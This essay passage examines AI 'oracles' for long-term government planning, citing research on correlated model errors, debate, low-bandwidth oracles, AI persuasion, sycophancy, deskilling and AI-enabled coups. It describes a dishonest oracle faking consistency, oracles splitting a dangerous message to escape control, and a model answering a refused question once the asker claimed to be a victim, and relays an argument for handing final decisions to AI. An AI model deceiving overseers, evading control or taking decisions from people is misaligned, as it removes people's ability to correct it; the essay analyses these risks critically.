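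Once developers train a model to pass consistency tests, passing them is weaker evidence that the model understands the world. It would be more reassuring if consistency improved without anyone aiming for it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites one study in which researchers trained a model only on the outcomes of its forecasts, and its consistency improved.

A dishonest oracle could also pass by making its answers consistent. If it wanted officials to believe the 65% figure, it could raise the 70% to about 88%, and all four numbers would fit together. People could check the 40% figure against events in 2040, but they couldn't check the other three until 2060.

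### Comparing several oracles

A government could put the same question to several oracles built by different teams. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in a 2012 paper that an answer the oracles agree on is likely to be true. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so oracles that have different goals and cannot communicate would struggle to settle on the same lie. Honest mistakes should also differ from one system to another.

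Agreement between oracles is less convincing if they learned from the same text. If every news report repeats a government's denial that it has a secret laboratory, the oracles could agree on the denial as easily as on the truth. A very capable oracle might also predict the others' answers and match them without communicating.

Existing models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong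 option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

As a made-up example, suppose two oracles each get 10% of such questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is false only about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 80% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 87% of the time. An answer they agree on is then false about 7% of the time, which is not much better than the 10% error rate of either oracle alone.

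Different AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also older, but *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 still made very similar forecasts on 113 questions.

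Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting startup Mantic, looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Excluding Grok 4 worsened the score by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but it was especially valuable because it differed more from the others. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used past questions to learn a weight for each of 15 models, and the weighted forecast beat each model on new questions. A planner can't learn such weights for 50-year forecasts, because there are no past results to learn from.

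A government that wants independent opinions should choose oracles that tend to make different mistakes, and perhaps train them on different sources. Disagreement is useful in any case, because it means at least one oracle is wrong and shows officials which answers to check.

### Debate before a human judge

When two oracles disagree, officials need a way to decide between them. Some AI safety researchers propose a debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Exposing the other's false claims helps each model win. The researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so that judges could settle questions they could not answer alone.

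Debate between two models is one answer to the claim that people can't check a plan powerful enough to matter. Suppose one model claims that a strategy resting on 500 linked predictions will work, and a second model, the critic, claims that it won't. The judge can't review all 500 predictions, but the critic can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after nine rounds the debate is about a single prediction. If that prediction concerns who owns an enzyme factory, the judge can look it up.

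Researchers usually test debate by giving two models a passage that the judge can't see. The models argue for different answers to a question about the passage, quoting from it as evidence. Debate has helped judges in some of these experiments, but no evidence can settle a dispute about 2060 the way a quotation can settle one about a passage. A model arguing against a strategy may narrow the debate to whether a future government will tolerate inspections, and the judge may find that question as hard to answer as whether the whole strategy is good.

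Shared false beliefs also weaken debate, because neither debater will challenge them. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that forecasts improve when different models discuss a question, but not when copies of one model do. Those discussions had no human judge, but the finding suggests that debaters should come from different developers.

Training a model to win debates also removes the main attraction of an oracle, which is that it is not an agent. The model becomes an agent because it chooses its words for their effect on the judge. Debate is safe only if true arguments win more often than merely persuasive ones, and that depends on the judge as well as the models.

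### Having later systems grade today's advice

Another proposal is to let better systems judge the advice later. An oracle recommends a strategy today, and its users agree that in ten years the most trusted AI available will grade the recommendation out of 100. Forecasters, who may be AIs, then predict the grade. If they expect a grade of 71 for one treaty draft and 55 for another, officials have a reason to prefer the first draft now.

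The later system could grade both the draft that became law and the drafts that nobody adopted. This would let developers score competing policies even though only one will be tried. But the grades for the unadopted drafts would rest on a judgement about what would have happened, not on an observed result.

The grader could be wrong in the same way as the adviser. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges, using each judge's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The overrating was particularly large for some models from the judge's own company. A system in 2036 that is better than today's oracle, but has inherited some of its mistakes, would probably overrate the oracle's advice too.

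Developers would also have to be careful about using the grades for training. Rewarding an oracle for a high grade in 2036 would create an incentive to give advice today that could influence which system does the grading and what that system treats as true. LawZero's rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers would forbid such a reward.

### Short answers

Where people can't check an answer well, they can at least limit how much harm it could do. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the low-bandwidth oracle for this purpose, and it must choose from a fixed list of permitted answers. As a worst case, they assume that the system is superintelligent and wants to escape, and that some possible message would persuade people to release it. The oracle's designers therefore allow only answers they are confident can't have this effect. For example, they might estimate the length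 of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

The oracle can still help with questions whose answers are hard to judge. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, then funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out than the random one. The design works badly for questions with self-fulfilling answers because this oracle, unlike the counterfactual one, is rewarded for answers that people have read.

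The main objection to limiting an oracle to short answers is that people can combine them into a long one. If the longest safe message is five bits, an oracle has 32 possible answers, and the designers can examine each one. But two such answers have 1,024 possible combinations. At the extreme, someone could get an oracle to write a program that would take over the world by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then the second, and so on.

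The problem can also arise from more sensible questions. Suppose officials ask a yes-or-no question about each clause of the twenty-clause treaty described earlier, such as whether to license small suppliers, and follow every answer. The oracle is then choosing one of over a million possible treaties, although each answer looks harmless by itself.

Armstrong and O'Rourke respond by requiring a myopic oracle, whose objective depends only on its next answer, so it gains nothing from a plan spread over many answers. If officials use several oracles, they must also check and reward each answer before asking for the next. Otherwise two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and both benefit when people read the whole. Officials could also fix all their questions in advance, so that no answer influences what they ask next.

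Long-run planning makes the second precaution very hard to follow. Officials can't wait until 2060 to check one answer before they ask for another, so many answers would be unchecked at the same time. An irreversible decision may also depend on a single bit, such as a false "yes" when a government asks whether a new technology is safe to release.

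## Persuasion, dependence and power among those who ask

An oracle that can only answer yes or no has little room to persuade anyone. But officials will usually want reasons too, and even bad reasons can change people's minds. An oracle that never tries to influence its readers could still weaken their judgement, or give the people who control it too much power over everyone else.

### How persuasive AI already is

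The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covered 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

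The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions, and they had good reason to try hard. They helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
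| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. People also couldn't tell when they were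 being misled. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Officials know more than most participants did, but that knowledge may not protect them much against AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

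Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring when a decision is irreversible, because a minister only has to be convinced at the time of signing.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The results therefore show what AI can do when told to persuade, not that an oracle would try. A predictor with no stake in outcomes would have no reason to persuade anyone, but its owner could ask it which of ten messages is most likely to change a minister's mind, and send that one.

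Ministries could limit the risk by requiring short reports and allowing a few days to read them. This would remove the AI's advantage in volume, though the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

### Telling people what they want to hear

An adviser can also mislead people by agreeing with them, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

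The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that could disagree with them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports similar results from the later published version, with 2,405 participants. Lee told reporters that delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

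Newer models may be less sycophantic. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, though this is the company's own assessment.

Researchers usually blame sycophancy on training that rewards models for answers people like. If that were the whole explanation, a system trained only to predict would not be sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

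| Test | Trained only to predict text | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 43–68% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion, given two options | 71–72% | 92–94% |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 41–53% | 74–87% |

All three kinds of sycophancy were present before later training began. The first kind then became less common in every model, but the training made the other two worse. The figures for the early versions are rough because those versions often produced incoherent text that the researchers had to filter out.

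These findings apply directly to an oracle built on an ordinary language model, even one that was never trained on human approval. They apply less clearly to a design such as Scientist AI, which is meant to estimate what is true rather than what text comes next. It would treat an official's opinion as something she said, which might still be evidence, since officials are often well informed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's view by more than the evidence justifies.

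A method from *BASIL* (2025) helps to separate the two by comparing the probability a model gives when it is told that someone else holds a belief with the probability it gives when it is told that the user holds it. Suppose an oracle gives the DNA treaty a 40% chance of collapse. It raises this to 45% if told that an analyst expects a collapse, and to 60% if told that the official asking the question expects one. In log-odds, the estimate rises by 0.2 when the view is the analyst's and by a further 0.6 when it is the official's. If the official knows no more than the analyst, the further rise should be zero.

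An oracle can also reinforce a mistaken view using only true statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this can happen even to a rational reader. Suppose an official is 60% sure that fines make suppliers screen their orders. The oracle gives her five real cases where fines worked. She thinks each case is twice as likely to turn up if her view is right as if it is wrong, so her confidence rises to 98%. But if the oracle was looking for cases that fit her view, and would have found five either way, the cases are not evidence for her view and she should still be 60% sure.

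An oracle that gives only a probability avoids this problem, but one that explains its answer has to choose what to mention. Officials can partly protect themselves by not revealing their own view and by asking for the best evidence on each side.

### Losing the ability to disagree

If an oracle's advice is usually right, following it is sensible. Suppose an oracle answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an experienced official answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the oracle is right 89% of the time. Unless the official can tell when the oracle is wrong, she will do better by always accepting its answer.

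But she then gets no practice at making decisions. If her own accuracy falls to 60%, the oracle will be right in 93% of their disagreements, so she will have even less reason to trust herself. She still signs every decision but no longer has any real control over its content.

There is some evidence that people lose skills this way. In a 2025 study of four Polish medical centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after AI came into routine use at their centres. The share in which doctors found a potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later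 exam without it, compared with students who never had one. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on strategic judgement. Cheng's worry, quoted in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), that people who rely on AI advice will lose the skill to handle difficult social situations is also unproven. But the risk of losing skill looks serious in long-run planning, because mistakes take so long to show. A doctor finds out fairly soon if she has missed something, but an official who defers to a 50-year forecast will have retired before anyone knows whether she was right to. By then, her successors may never have made such a decision without an oracle.

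Governments could slow the decline by making officials write down their own forecast and reasons before they see the oracle's. They could also have officials make some reversible decisions without any advice. The counterfactual oracle would force them to do this after each erasure, since nobody reads its answer then, but erasures in one case in a hundred would give officials little practice.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a whole society could lose control in a similar way. It argues that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step may look sensible, since a firm or government that refuses to use AI falls behind. This can happen without any AI plotting against people.

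One objection is that people would notice and vote to stop it, especially if honest AI advisers warned them. That would help, but a country may know it is losing control and still be afraid to slow down while its rivals don't. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) raises another objection in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*: losing control would be good if the right kind of AI took over.

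The argument is weaker for an oracle than for AI in general. A system that only answers questions doesn't replace soldiers or factory workers, so a government with an oracle still needs most of its citizens. But it needs its analysts and advisers less, and they are the people who could otherwise tell a minister that the oracle is wrong.

### What an oracle does for its owner

An oracle that answers honestly and has no goals of its own could still be dangerous if only one group can use it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their 2012 paper about the power that the first group to build an oracle would have. A government with the only oracle would have, in every negotiation, market and war, the kind of advantage held by the player in the treasure game who alone knows where the treasure is.

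It could also use the oracle against its own people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. They are particularly worried about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

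The first two mostly concern AI that acts, but exclusive access matters just as much for an oracle. Suppose a president needs five commanders to obey an illegal order. If each has a 70% chance of obeying, there is about a 17% chance that all five will. He would still need soldiers if he had an oracle, but if it could find him five commanders with a 95% chance each, the chance that all five obey would rise to about 77%.

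LawZero's safety argument doesn't cover this, since it excludes deliberate misuse by the people in control. A guardrail could block the answer if its designers had counted a coup as a harm, but an owner who wanted a coup could change the definition of harm or remove the guardrail.

Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that even a safe method might become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. LawZero has appointed a board to help it decide whom to work with and how to share its research. Its members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A good board can stop LawZero from helping a would-be dictator, but it can't do much about a government that uses LawZero's published papers to build its own predictor.

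### Four ways to control an oracle

People could share out or restrain this power in several ways, and could combine some of them.

| Arrangement | Secrecy | Rivalry | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public oracle | Nobody gets private answers | No user has a lead, but the operator might | Attackers get the same help as defenders |
| Many competing advisers | Questions stay private | Each side can check the others' claims, or use its own adviser to race | The least careful provider may give it to anyone |
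| International oversight | Member states see one another's questions | Members share the lead, but outsiders may build their own oracle | Members can restrict it, and keep it for themselves |
| Published questions and answers | Outsiders can spot misuse | Rivals learn what a government fears | Publication spreads it |

A single public oracle would do the most to stop one government from getting ahead. But everyone would share its mistakes, and whoever ran it would have great power. It would also handle dangerous knowledge poorly. In the conflicts that Mattsson and colleagues model, public advice that fully helps the defender also helps the attacker.

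The operator could instead give the full answer only to people it has identified as defenders, but it can't just take their word. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When the researchers claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch out for, it listed the tactics. An oracle that knows how to make a virus would therefore need a list of approved users, and whoever kept the list would decide who gets the oracle's power.

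Having several competing advisers avoids giving that power to one organisation. If one company's system slants its answers, people can compare them with another's. But Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the model that flattered them, which suggests that competition could favour the wrong advisers. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health rather than the patient's wishes and has duties to the public. The post suggests testing AI systems for the reasoning habits people would want in such an adviser. Buyers could then choose by test results, though some would still choose the flattering adviser.

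The companies would also keep some influence, even if everyone had equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the suppliers of persuasive AI could tilt a public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Having a few large suppliers might not be very different from having one.

International oversight could prevent a single state from using an oracle for conquest, particularly if a supermajority of members had to approve each question, as the 2012 paper recommended for oracles generally. But the same rule could stop a small country from asking how to defend itself against a large one with many allies. Members would also have to reveal their concerns to ask about them. A government that suspected another member of cheating on the DNA treaty might prefer to say nothing or to build its own oracle.

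Publishing the questions and answers is the simplest check on misuse, because an official is less likely to ask how to rig an election if voters will read the question. Publication would be safer after a delay, such as ten years. The government could release a digital fingerprint of each exchange immediately, so that nobody could alter the record undetected before the text came out. But ten years is too long to wait if an official asked about a coup, so a court or a committee of opposition politicians would need to see the exchanges sooner.

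For most purposes, the best of these options is probably several independent oracles with a record that courts and legislatures can inspect. For questions about weapons, restricted access under international oversight looks better, despite the power it gives the members. Neither option would work without a way to detect oracles that governments keep secret.

Politicians have already started asking AI for advice. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The public learned this only because *New Scientist* obtained his conversations through a freedom-of-information request in March 2025. That August, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a Swedish professor of responsible AI, objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT.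 These were minor uses, and there is no sign that either man handed over a decision.

### Whether people should keep the final decision

So far the discussion has assumed that people ought to stay in control. Bentham's Bulldog disagrees, and argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The case goes roughly like this:

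1. AI could become more virtuous than people, more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.
2. Almost every past society did terrible things that it thought were acceptable, and it would be surprising if ours were the first exception.
3. People often ignore moral advice they find inconvenient, so an AI that only gave advice would leave many of the worst mistakes in place.
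4. People would therefore make better decisions possible by giving up the final say.

The third step directly challenges oracles, because even if one told us that digital minds were suffering on an enormous scale, we might well carry on as before. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting people overrule a superintelligent AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Under the proposal, people should hand over to the AI only once they have strong evidence that it isn't scheming, is better at philosophy than the best humans, and has stable but open-minded values. It should first have proved itself on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spent some time advising on the important decisions. To prevent power grabs, governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan. Humans could keep the solar system and leave the AI to decide what happens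 in the rest of the universe.

We know that Carlsen is better at chess than a beginner because he wins, and anybody can check who won. An AI could build a similar record in forecasting or running a company, but not in ethics, where nobody can check the result. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers about whether the AI is better than they are. Philosophers can recognise a good argument, but they disagree about most of the conclusions that matter here, and they might be as easy to persuade as everyone else. Agreement between AI systems from different companies would be some evidence, but weaker than it looks, since such systems share many mistakes.

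Another reply is that handing over power would be hard to undo, whereas people who keep it for now can still hand it over later. Bentham's Bulldog answers that leaving power with people is risky too, because they have locked in harmful institutions for centuries, and proposes a legal process for taking power back. To use that process, people would have to recognize that something had gone wrong, despite having made few important decisions for years, and resist the arguments of a system far more persuasive than they are.

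Giving this power away also raises the question of whether anyone has the right to do so on everyone else's behalf. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that digital minds might one day vastly outnumber humans and deserve political rights. But voters can remove their representatives, who also have to live under the same laws. If digital minds do deserve a vote, that is a reason to share power with them, not to give it to whichever system seems wisest.

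The best argument for handing decisions over to an AI is speed. If important decisions come every few hours, a government that takes a month over each will make nearly all of them too late. Even then, people could set rules in advance and delegate only urgent decisions that they could later reverse, such as isolating a computer network during an attack. Decisions about who may settle other star systems will rarely be that urgent, and would be the last to delegate.

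An oracle could help with the period of consultation that Bentham's Bulldog wants, because people could learn from its forecasts how far to trust AI on questions of fact. But accurate forecasts wouldn't show that the oracle was safe to put in charge. A system that makes decisions for humanity would be an agent, so the safety argument for a predictor with no stake in the outcome would no longer apply.
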